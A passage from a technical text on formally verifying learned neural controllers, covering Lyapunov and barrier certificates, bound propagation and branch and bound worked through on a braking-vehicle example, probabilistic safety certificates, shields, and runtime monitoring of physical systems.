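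1. Adjust the weights to reduce a penalty, which at each sampled state x is max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ). Here δ is the drop they want in V.
2. Every ten passes, search for states where V rises, by moving random states in the direction that increases V(x⁺) − V(x). Add any violations to the training data.
3. After 500 passes, run a verifier on the whole region. If it finds a violation, add that state to the data and start again.

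The search in step 2 is fast but can miss violations, so only step 3 can give a proof. The loop may never end, because a change that corrects V at one state can make it wrong at another.

A loop of this kind depends heavily on its starting point. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, used only such a loop to train controllers to balance a pole on a cart, and none of the controllers passed even a test on sampled runs. When they first trained the networks on a balanced mix of states from inside and outside the estimated recoverable set, every training run ended in a proof. Random sampling could not supply that mix, because the final estimate of the set filled less than 1 per cent of the training region.

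The right architecture leaves the verifier less to check. A Lyapunov function must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the target is x = 0 and g is any network, the function

V(x) = max(0, g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁

has both properties whatever the weights are. Here ε is a small positive number and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. The verifier then has to check only that V falls. Ledesma Martin and Pauli got better results from V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the design of the network G limits how much it can stretch or shrink distances. On the pendulum, this version passed the verifier in the first round in all five runs, while the one above needed nine rounds on average.

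Proving that V falls throughout a box of states is not enough, because the system might leave the box while V is still falling. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, therefore give the verifier this condition for every x in the box:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box,

with κ between 0 and 1. A run that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there, and V keeps falling. If all these states are also in the safe set, one certificate proves both closure and convergence, and the switching rule can treat "V below ρ" as the recoverable set.

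Training can also satisfy this condition uselessly, by making V at least ρ almost everywhere. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by adding a penalty when too few sampled states have V below ρ. A claim to have verified a neural certificate therefore means little without the size of the region where V is below ρ.

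### An interval passes through two neurons

Suppose a trained fallback for the braking vehicle uses two neurons to choose its deceleration b from the speed v:

h₁ = max(0, v),  h₂ = max(0, v − 5),  b = h₁ − h₂.

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU and is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. This network brakes at 5 m/s² above 5 m/s and more gently below. The gentler braking is more comfortable, but the vehicle needs 4.75 m to stop from 5 m/s instead of 2.5 m. To use speed as the progress measure, we must prove that b is positive. We start with speeds from 1 to 14 m/s.

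Interval propagation computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. If v lies between 1 and 14, so does h₁. Since v − 5 lies between −4 and 9, h₂ lies between 0 and 9. The computed lower bound on b is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, which is −8, and the upper bound is 14. This range necessarily contains the true range of 1 to 5, but it also includes negative values, so it doesn't rule out a fallback that accelerates. The lower bound is too low because it combines h₁ at 1 m/s with h₂ at 14 m/s, although the vehicle cannot have both speeds at once.

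Branch and bound splits the interval wherever the result is inconclusive and tries again.

| Speed (m/s) | h₁ | h₂ | Computed range of b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 1 to 14 | 0 to 9 | −8 to 14 | split |
| 1 to 7.5 | 1 to 7.5 | 0 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 7.5 | split |
| 7.5 to 14 | 7.5 to 14 | 2.5 to 9 | −1.5 to 11.5 | split |
| 1 to 4.25 | 1 to 4.25 | 0 | 1 to 4.25 | proved |
| 4.25 to 7.5 | 4.25 to 7.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 1.75 to 7.5 | proved |
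| 7.5 to 10.75 | 7.5 to 10.75 | 2.5 to 5.75 | 1.75 to 8.25 | proved |
| 10.75 to 14 | 10.75 to 14 | 5.75 to 9 | 1.75 to 8.25 | proved |

Linear bound propagation avoids the splitting here by bounding each neuron with straight lines in v. On the whole interval h₁ equals v, and h₂ lies below the line that joins its two end points, 9(v − 1)/13. It follows that

b ≥ v − 9(v − 1)/13 = (4v + 9)/13,

which is at least 1 for every speed from 1 m/s up. The lower line h₂ ≥ v − 5 gives b ≤ 5, so in this example the bounds are exact. In larger networks the errors of many neurons add up, and verifiers need both the lines and the splitting.

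### Constraint solvers and bound propagation

A constraint solver searches for a state that satisfies the assumptions and violates the conclusion. If it can rule out every such state, the conclusion is proved. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a mixed-integer solver, which gives each neuron that may be on or off a variable a equal to 1 or 0. For h₂ the constraints are

h₂ − s = v − 5,  0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 9a,  0 ≤ s ≤ 4(1 − a).

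When a = 1, s must be 0 and h₂ is v − 5. When a = 0, h₂ is 0. The lowest b is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the solver finds the exact minimum of 1. But n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Solvers discard many of them early, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in n.

This encoding represents the network exactly, but the equations of motion are usually nonlinear. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells and enclose the motion in each cell between linear bounds. If the solver then proves that V decreases, the proof also holds for the original equations, but a violation it reports may exist only in the approximation. The solver dReal accepts nonlinear formulas directly but becomes slow as networks grow.

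The main alternative is α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it usually starts by looking for a counterexample, then computes bounds once for the whole region, and splits the region into boxes only if neither step gives an answer. To split a box, it multiplies each side's length by the slope of the linear bound along that side and cuts the side with the largest product. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

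In continuous time, the decrease condition multiplies the slope of V by the rate at which the state changes, and products are hard to bound tightly with planes. If x and y both range from −r to r, the standard lower bound on xy is −r² at the centre of the box, where the true product is 0. Halving every side cuts this error to a quarter but splits one box into 2ⁿ in n dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions, and proposes tighter bounds based on limits on the network's slope and curvature.

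### Why the last few centimetres per second are hard

Below 5 m/s, the two-neuron fallback reduces the speed v by 0.1v in each decision period, so the reduction shrinks to zero at a standstill. A verifier therefore cannot prove a strict decrease on any interval that includes v = 0. Splitting the interval does not help, because one of the pieces still includes v = 0. Every Lyapunov function has this problem at its equilibrium.

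Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check. They point out that, under some further conditions, such a check can show that the system ends up close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it.

The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues chooses the excluded states more carefully, as those where V is at most c₁. Suppose V decreases whenever it is between c₁ and a larger number c₂, and the system cannot leave through the sides of the box. Then every run that starts with V at most c₂ reaches the excluded set in finite time and stays there. With c₁ = 0.1 m/s, our vehicle reaches this set from 14 m/s in 5.6 s. This guarantee is often enough for a fallback, because its target is a set of states rather than a single point. The theorem applies to continuous time, where a system cannot leave the excluded set without crossing its boundary. In a discrete-time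 model, the proof must also show that no single step jumps out of the set.

Another option is to allow a small tolerance. In the tutorial's example code, the verifier accepts V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. V can then settle at any value up to about 10⁻⁵, so this too proves convergence to a small set. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which studies a controller that keeps an iron ball floating at a set height, uses a linear approximation close to the equilibrium and dReal for the rest of the region. The eigenvalues of the approximation all have negative real parts, so small deviations die out. The two methods together cover the whole region only if the approximation is good enough throughout the neighbourhood excluded from the dReal check.

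A proof that excludes a neighbourhood of the equilibrium can miss a real fault. If training left our network's deceleration 0.01 m/s² too low at every speed, the vehicle would settle at 0.01 m/s instead of stopping, and would creep 36 m toward the wall in an hour. A proof that leaves out speeds below 0.1 m/s would not reveal this. Li and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that two earlier methods had a similar fault: the controllers did not hold the system at the intended equilibrium, so the methods' guarantees of convergence were unsound. The remedy is to subtract the network's output at the equilibrium from its output everywhere, so that the output at the equilibrium is correct by construction.

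### The largest systems with proofs

Most recent progress has come from training networks to be easy to verify. Training on counterexamples makes V fall at individual states but does not tighten the verifier's bounds, so the verifier may still have to split the region many times. Shi and colleagues instead train on the bounds. They divide the region into boxes, compute the worst violation the verifier cannot rule out in each box, and adjust the weights to reduce it. During training, they split any box that still fails, and the final verification starts from the resulting boxes.

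The table gives their results from the version published in 2026. The last column is the volume of the verified region divided by the volume of the box they searched.

| System | State variables | Verification time | Boxes examined in final check | Share of box verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 1.8 s | 12 | 88% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 2.7 s | 17,940 | 8% |
| Take-off and landing in a vertical plane | 6 | 16 s | 41 million | 0.9% |
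| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 49 s | 154 million | 1.0% |
| The same, with an estimated state | 8 | 48 min | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

For the six-variable quadrotor, the best earlier method took 1.1 hours and verified a region one-sixteenth the size of the new method's. For the eight-variable version, it took 8.9 hours and verified a region 1/164 the size. Verifying the eight-variable version from scratch did not finish in 12 hours, so reusing the training boxes was essential.

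The percentages are small partly because the boxes have many dimensions. In six dimensions, shrinking every side of a box to 46 per cent of its length leaves 1 per cent of the volume, and in eight dimensions, shrinking every side to about 43 per cent leaves 0.1 per cent. But the eight-variable box was also much smaller to begin with.

These proofs are about step-by-step models, which may be approximations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use Euler's method, which treats the rates of change as constant during each step. If our vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.1 s, Euler's method puts it 1.5 cm too far from the wall. A proof for the physical machine has to include this error as a disturbance.

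Working in continuous time avoids the error but makes verification much slower. In the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, verifying the cart with a pole took 21 hours, although the verified region was also far larger than in the table. For the quadrotor in a vertical plane, the verifier took 58 hours to prove that a single set was invariant, and it did not prove convergence. The hardest test was a full quadrotor with 12 state variables. More than a million sampled runs all reached the target, but long searches often still found states where V did not decrease. V is therefore not a valid certificate for the controller, though the controller may well be good.

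Verification tools have become much faster. On six problems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds each, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours.

The verified networks are tiny by modern standards. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controller has 177 parameters, and its most successful certificate has 342. A network also isn't always the best certificate. On the pendulum, their best network verified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a quadratic function. But on the path-following vehicle, the quadratic function verified a larger area than the network, 56 compared with 24, and took less than half the time. It makes sense to try a quadratic function first.

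Larger networks can be verified for barrier functions. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, more than 66,000 parameters, in 145 s on an old consumer graphics card. dReal ran out of time on the same network. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to verification time. A much smaller network, with two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes because the verifier had to examine three million regions.

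Vertovec and colleagues prove that in every state of the set, some allowed action satisfies the barrier inequality. This shows that a safe fallback exists, but the engineer still has to build one that picks such an action. To verify a particular learned fallback, the engineer has to replace "some action" in the formula with that network's output.

### Distilling the network into a program

If the full network is too hard to verify, engineers can use it to find something simpler. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a network that balances a pendulum and search for a short program that behaves similarly. They fix the form of the program in advance. For the pendulum it multiplies the angle η and the angular velocity ω by two unknown numbers and adds the results. A random search adjusts the two numbers so that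 the program's actions stay close to the network's along simulated runs, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. The result was

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

A constraint solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases as the program runs. Such an E proves that the program keeps the pendulum safe from every starting state, which here means any state within 20 degrees of upright. If the solver finds no suitable E, the method uses counterexamples to look for other programs.

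The proof covers only the program. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the network as the learned controller and use the program as the fallback, with the states where E ≤ 0 as its recoverable set. They report that this typically slows the system by a few per cent at most.

Distillation works because a fallback doesn't need the network's full ability. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but not learn to walk efficiently, and standing up may be all that safety requires. For a quadrotor that has to recover from a tumble, a program this simple may be safe only in a small region. The proof also covers only an approximation of the pendulum, because the solver requires polynomials and the method replaces other functions with Taylor approximations. The usual cubic approximation of the sine is 7.5 per cent too low at 90 degrees. A proof for the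 real pendulum would have to treat that difference as a disturbance.

### Shielding only where verification failed

A partly verified network can still be useful. In the particle experiment, Corsi and colleagues found that a shield prevented all collisions but made the system 31 to 40 times slower. The shield checked every action but changed only 5 to 11 per cent of them. They therefore use verification to find where the shield is unnecessary.

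A sampling program divides the inputs into regions and labels each one as probably safe or unsafe. The verifier Marabou then checks every region labelled safe and relabels those where it finds a violation. This proves the network safe in the regions still labelled safe, so the shield has to run only in the others.

The particle problem had about 60,000 unsafe regions, so even checking whether the current input lies in one takes time. Corsi and colleagues merge them into fewer, larger regions. If a merged region includes some safe inputs, the shield runs more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

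For a guarded vehicle, verification must show that the network's action avoids an immediate collision and also leaves the vehicle in the fallback's recoverable set one period later.

### Retraining after an intervention

A fallback's interventions also show where the learned controller needs more training. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the controller, a neural network, whenever the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, but these go only to a simulator, which predicts the state one step later. An action that would take the system out of the recoverable set receives a large penalty, and any other action receives a reward for performance. The network's weights stay fixed from when it regains control until the next intervention.

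Phan and colleagues compared training the network on the fallback's corrections with penalising it for bad proposals. They used a pendulum and two learning algorithms, with a million training steps for each, and tested every network from the same 1,000 starting states. The networks trained on corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while the penalised networks never did. This is probably because training on corrections left out the consequences of the networks' own bad proposals.

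Phan and colleagues offer two rules for returning control from the fallback to the retrained network. The first simulates the network for a fixed time and returns control if the network would not trigger the fallback. The simulation includes the network's first action after it regains control, which the microgrid design discussed earlier did not test. The second returns control once the state is far enough from any state that would trigger the fallback. The printed formula for this rule should use the distance to the nearest such state, but it uses the distance to the farthest, which would usually return control at once.

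The black-box proof still holds after this retraining, but if even one weight of a verified fallback or certificate changes, the verifier has to run again.

### Limits of principle and limits of present tools

More computing power cannot fix some failures of the train-and-verify loop. The networks in this section are continuous functions, so the theorem about obstacles and unwanted stopping points applies to them. No continuous network can bring a robot to its goal from every position around a pillar, however long it is trained. The loop would keep finding counterexamples, which an engineer could easily mistake for a training problem.

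Verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete, as Corsi and colleagues note, so no known method is fast on every network. That is a worst-case result, and training for verifiability helps because it avoids the hard cases. The limit on the state's dimension depends more on the verification method. Dividing each of 12 axes into ten pieces gives a trillion boxes, which would take about 12 days to check at the speed of Shi and colleagues' largest run. With 20 pieces per axis, it would take about 136 years. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal activations as well as on the state, which might scale better.

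A small colour camera image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, far too many for a verifier to split the range of possible images into boxes. Verification also needs a formula defining which images a camera can produce 10 m from a wall, in any weather and with any paint on the wall, and more computing power would not supply one. Engineers can instead assume a bound on the error in the estimated distance and verify the controller for every error within it, but they then have to test the bound itself.

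Rounding errors are a problem in current verification tools. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the single-precision arithmetic common on graphics cards, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A verifier that ignores such errors could report a decrease that does not exist, most likely near the equilibrium, where the true decrease is tiny. It can avoid this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Otherwise, engineers should require the bound to be below zero by more than the possible rounding error.

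Verifiers can also contain programming errors. A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the model from the reported state, but a claim that the network is verified is much harder to confirm. One precaution is to insert a known fault into the network and see whether the verifier finds it. A stronger precaution is to have the verifier produce a proof that a small, separate program checks in exact arithmetic, as Hellwig and colleagues did with zonotopes. Errors in the surrounding code matter too. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier controller for the take-off and landing problem whose training stopped working after another group found and fixed a mistake in the implementation.

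Finally, the installed network may differ from the verified one, because engineers often store weights and intermediate values in fewer bits to save memory and time. If an 8-bit version of our two-neuron fallback represents decelerations from −14 to 14 m/s² in 255 equal steps, rounding can change its output by up to 0.055 m/s². Between 1 and 14 m/s, this error is harmless because the verified deceleration is at least 1 m/s². At a standstill, it is more than five times as large as the error that made the vehicle creep toward the wall. Engineers should verify the exact version they will install, or include a bound on the difference in the formula.

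## Bounding the probability of failure under random disturbances

Most of the proofs so far cover every disturbance within stated limits, such as brakes that deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², but Gaussian (normally distributed) noise has no such limits.

### Why "never" and "at every step" are too strong

Suppose the deceleration in each decision period is Gaussian, with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Then no gap is large enough to rule out a collision, because the brakes might not slow the vehicle before it reaches the wall. In about one period in 3.5 million, the deceleration is negative and the vehicle speeds up, but on average the speed still falls by 0.5 m/s per period.

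A machine that never comes to rest will eventually leave any bounded safe set under Gaussian noise of constant strength. If its chance of leaving is at least one in a million at every step, and it takes ten steps a second, it has at least an even chance of leaving within 20 hours.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a related result for disturbances that can take any value within known limits. A system has a positive chance of staying in a closed and bounded safe set forever, from at least one state, exactly when the safe set contains a smaller set that no such disturbance can make the system leave. The braking vehicle has such a set because a parked vehicle stays parked. A safety proof for the vehicle therefore has to bound only the risk of a collision before it stops.

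### Supermartingales

A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the state whose expected next value is no higher than its present value:

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x).

Suppose that V is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Freezing V the first time it reaches 1 or more in a run cannot raise its expected value, so the expected frozen value after n steps is still at most 0.01. Let q be the probability that V reaches 1 within n steps. Those runs contribute at least q to the expected value and the others contribute at least zero, so q ≤ 0.01. This holds for every n, so the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent.

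This is Ville's inequality. Unlike a sum of per-step risks, the bound does not grow with the length of the run. The disturbances at different steps don't have to be independent, as long as the one-step inequality holds given everything that has happened so far.

### A vehicle on an icy slope

Suppose our vehicle has a reverse gear and stands 4 m from the wall on an icy slope. It has to back up to a mark 6 m from the wall. Each attempt moves it 1 m away from the wall with probability ¾, but otherwise it slides 1 m toward the wall. If d is the gap in metres, V = 3^(−d) is a certificate, because

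¾ · 3^(−d−1) + ¼ · 3^(−d+1) = 3^(−d).

| Gap (m) | Bound from V | Exact chance of hitting the wall before reaching the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 1.23% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 3.70% | 3.57% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In one run in ten, the vehicle slides back to 2 m from the wall before reaching the mark, which raises V to nine times its starting value. The proof covers these runs. About 11 per cent of them end at the wall, so the exact risk from the start is 1.1 per cent. The bound of 1.23 per cent also applies only from the start, and not to a vehicle that has already slid to 2 m.

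We cannot use this V to prove that the vehicle reaches the mark, because its expected value never falls. The distance to the mark falls by half a metre per attempt on average, so the expected number of attempts before the run ends is at most four. But distance is a poor safety certificate. If we divide it by 6 so that it equals 1 at the wall, it starts at 2/6, which only shows that the risk is at most 33 per cent.

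Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require one function to do both jobs. To prove that the system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, a reach-avoid supermartingale must satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
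- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

Because of the last condition, the system takes at most 1/ε steps on average to reach either the target or the level 1/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, it reaches that level with probability at most 1 − p, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

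On the icy slope, we can take the first certificate and add a small multiple of the distance left to the mark, which gives 3^(−d) + 0.001(6 − d). This function starts at 0.0143, is more than 1 at the wall, and falls by 0.0005 per attempt on average. After rescaling, it proves that the vehicle reaches the mark with a probability of at least 98.5 per cent.

Designing for both goals at once also helped in experiments by Žikelić and colleagues. For a pendulum, the bound on the chance of reaching the target safely was 47.9 per cent with a neural network trained only to prove arrival, and 92.1 per cent with one trained on all four conditions.

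### Bounds for a limited time

Under Gaussian noise, a machine that never rests needs a time limit. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, use a non-negative function B that is at least 1 in unsafe states and at most η at the start. Its expected value may rise by up to β per step. The same freezing argument then bounds the risk over N steps by

η + Nβ.

An hour at ten checks a second has 36,000 steps, so η = 0.001 and β = 0.0000001 give a bound of 0.46 per cent on the probability of failure during that hour.

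The program searches for B among polynomials or functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. Mazouz and colleagues tested it on more than 30 case studies with one to six state variables. In some of these, older tools could prove only that the probability of staying safe was at least 0, which is true of any system, while the new one proved a lower bound of 1.0. That bound must have been rounded up, since Gaussian noise always leaves some chance of failure.

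### The sizes and probabilities reached so far

High probabilities of safety are hard to prove with a neural certificate. To prove 99.9999 per cent, the certificate V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones. The verifier checks V at grid points and leaves a margin for how much V may vary between them, so a steep V requires a very fine grid.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. This helps on the icy slope, for example, because the logarithm of 3^(−d) is a straight line. They also compute tighter limits on how steep the network can be.

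| Work | State variables | Proved probability of reaching the target safely | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues, three problems | 2 | 90.4 to 93.3% | up to 3 hours |
| Badings and colleagues, four problems | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 s on average |
| Badings and colleagues, two problems | 3 | 99.9999% and 99.99% | about 7 to 8 min on average |
| Badings and colleagues, one problem | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | up to 90 min |

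These systems are smaller than the eight-variable quadrotor in the previous section, partly because the verifier has to bound an average over the noise at every grid point. It divides the range of the noise into cells, bounds V on each cell and weights the bounds by the cells' probabilities. Badings and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded and that its distribution is known. A claim of one failure in a million depends on the rarest disturbances, which engineers usually know least about.

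The exact risk on the icy slope rises from 1.1 to 2.8 per cent if the vehicle slides 30 per cent of the time instead of 25. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, handle uncertainty about such parameters by treating them as extra state variables that never change. The certificate must then satisfy its conditions for every parameter value in a stated range. Our certificate, 3^(−d), satisfies them for any sliding probability up to 25 per cent. Their certificates and policies can also depend on the parameters. They tested the method on random walks with continuous positions.

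Reinforcement learning usually estimates a value function, the expected future reward from each state, which may provide a candidate certificate with little extra work. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that with suitable rewards, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. The result covers only requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, and the experiments used a small grid world with exactly computed values. A trained network only approximates the value function, so a verifier would still have to check the resulting certificate.

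### Testing a certificate by betting

A certificate may stop being valid after deployment, but a single rise in V does not show this, since V can also rise by chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence through imaginary bets. On the icy slope, a monitor could start with a wealth of 1, multiply it by 1.375 after each slide and multiply it by 0.875 after each successful move. If the vehicle slides at most a quarter of the time, the expected wealth never rises, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

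The alarm may come too late for a single vehicle. If ours starts sliding half the time, the wealth typically takes about 32 attempts to reach 20, or about four recoveries, each with a one in three chance of ending at the wall. The method seems better suited to slow wear, or to a fleet that pools its observations. In a simulated building whose heating became 8 per cent less effective, the best monitor took a median of 3,043 observations to raise the alarm. With a 12 per cent loss, it took 732.

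### Probabilistic shields

If the model is a finite Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability, engineers can compute the risk directly. Let r(x, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from x. It is 1 in unsafe states, and r(x, 0) is 0 in all others. Elsewhere,

r(x, h) = min over u of Σ P(x⁺ | x, u) · r(x⁺, h − 1),

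where the sum runs over all possible next states x⁺. Könighofer and colleagues define a probabilistic shield that allows an action if, after it, this lowest risk is at most ε. They limit the number of steps because, over unlimited time, the shield would be almost as strict as one that allows no risk.

Suppose a braking vehicle in the crude three-cell icy-road model travels one cell too far with probability 0.1. At "three cells, fast", braking leads to "one cell, slow" with probability 0.1, and braking there causes a crash with probability 0.1, so the total risk is 1 per cent. The deletion algorithm removed "three cells, fast" because a crash was possible, but a shield with ε = 0.02 lets the vehicle enter it. The shield would still keep the vehicle out of "two cells, fast", where the risk is 19 per cent.

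However, ε does not limit the risk of the whole run. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the controller can choose a safe action or a risky one that fails 10 per cent of the time, and the specification allows a 10 per cent risk over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the controller could take only safe actions afterwards. A controller that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. A shield that tracks past risks avoids this, but it is harder to compute and may block an action because of an earlier risk that did no harm. Engineers who need a bound for the whole run have to limit the total risk, as in the section on run-time checks, or prove a certificate for the combined system.

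In a simulated delivery task, wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing a drone off course in each cell. Könighofer and colleagues trained the drone without a shield and with shields that looked 20 steps ahead. The unshielded drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With ε = 0 it flew around the buildings, and with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 it flew between them but kept slightly farther from them. Violations during training fell as ε fell. With the two shields that allowed some risk, the drone learned faster and earned higher rewards than with no shield or the strictest one.

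### What failure-free trials can show

Suppose a guarded vehicle completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p is therefore about 0.1 per cent. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the bound would be 0.16 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is at most one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free trials, or 342 years of continuous driving if each trial lasts an hour.

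The bound applies only to the distribution of conditions in the trials. A rare combination of speed and road surface might cause a crash every time but occur in only one trial in 2,000. The chance that it never occurs in the 3,000 trials is 22 per cent. A certificate covers every starting state it lists, including rare ones, but only if the model is right. Trials on the real vehicle don't depend on a model, so they are useful even when a proof exists.

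Wu and colleagues combine worst-case analysis with sampling. They assume that the equations of motion and the limits of the disturbance are known but its distribution is not. They first compute a set that the system never leaves under any disturbance within the limits, which requires no probabilities. They then use independent samples of the disturbance to bound the chance of reaching that set safely within a fixed time. With confidence 1 − δ in the samples, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε from every state in the certified region.

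### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor into a margin with a stated error rate. Suppose a neural network predicts the gap that will remain between the vehicle and the wall after the fallback stops it, and engineers have recorded 999 stops that they did not use for training. They sort the amounts by which the network overestimated the gap. If the 990th smallest is 0.8 m, the probability that the network will overestimate the next gap by more than 0.8 m is at most 1 per cent. The switching rule can therefore subtract 0.8 m from each prediction. For n recorded runs and an error rate α, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

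The method assumes that the new run and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The method works for any error distribution and any network, although a poor network needs a larger margin.

The error rate is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the stops are on wet roads, the network could be wrong by more than 0.8 m on 10 per cent of those stops and never on dry roads. The smallest error rate that 999 runs can support is 0.1 per cent, and a rate of one in a million would take 999,999 runs. Giacobbe and colleagues also note that monitoring based on predictions covers only a limited time ahead.

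A switching rule can break exchangeability. If engineers recorded stops from randomly chosen states, but the rule calls the fallback only when the vehicle is moving fast and close to the wall, the new stops differ from the recorded ones. The engineers have to record stops that start in the states where the rule will call the fallback, and repeat the calibration if they change the rule or retrain the learned controller.

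## Testing the assumptions on which the proof rests

A proof about a guarded controller shows that the system is safe if the model is right. A reviewer therefore has to find every premise in the proof and ask how it could be false. Suppose the fallback takes over at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall, which is exactly on the edge of the recoverable set. The table shows what happens if a single premise fails.

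| Premise | What happens instead | Speed at the wall | How to test the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: the brakes act at once | They take 0.5 s to build up to full force | 7.0 m/s | Record the deceleration from the moment of the command |
| Disturbances: the road is level | It slopes down at 5 per cent | 6.3 m/s | Survey the roads where the vehicle will drive |
| State estimation: the measured gap is correct | It is 2 m too long | 4.5 m/s | Compare the sensor with surveyed distances, including in rain |
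| Timing: the fallback acts at the check | It acts 0.3 s late | 7.7 m/s | Load the processor fully and log the longest delay |
| Actuator authority: the brakes deliver 5 m/s² | They deliver 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s | Make full stops with hot brakes, worn pads and a heavy load |
| Target state: a stopped vehicle is safe | A lorry is following closely | No impact with the wall | List the situations in which stopping causes harm |

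None of these failures is extreme. The last one is easy to miss because the vehicle does exactly what the proof says it will.

### Repairing the proof for weaker brakes

If the vehicle starts braking v²/10 metres from the wall and the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the square of its speed at the wall is v² − 2 × 4 × v²/10 = 0.2v². It hits the wall at 45 per cent of its original speed, however fast it was going.

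The fix is to redo the proof for the weaker brakes. The required gap at 20 m/s rises to the 50 m calculated earlier, and the highest speed allowed at any given gap falls by about 11 per cent. A learned controller that drives as fast as the limit allows takes 5 s to cover the last 50 m instead of 4.5 s. If the fallback takes over at 50 m and the brakes do deliver 5 m/s², the vehicle stops 10 m from the wall.

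The larger gap restores closure, but the vehicle can still miss the deadline for returning to the safer set. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it may need 3.5 s to return from 14 m/s, so the speed cap has to fall below 12 m/s to meet the 3 s deadline.

Margins also add up. Covering the weak brakes, the wrong gap measurement and the late start together takes 58 m at 20 m/s, 45 per cent more than the original limit. Engineers can't practically add a generous margin for every assumption, so they also need ways to detect a false assumption during operation.

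### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, generate such checks automatically from a model written in differential dynamic logic. They use three monitors:

- The **controller monitor** checks whether the verified model allows the action that the controller has chosen. If not, a verified fail-safe action replaces it.
- The **model monitor** compares the last two measured states and checks whether the model could have produced the change.
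- The **prediction monitor** checks whether the chosen action would stay safe until the next check even if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount.

Suppose the model of the braking vehicle allows any constant deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s² in each period. If the vehicle brakes for a time t without stopping, the model monitor has to test

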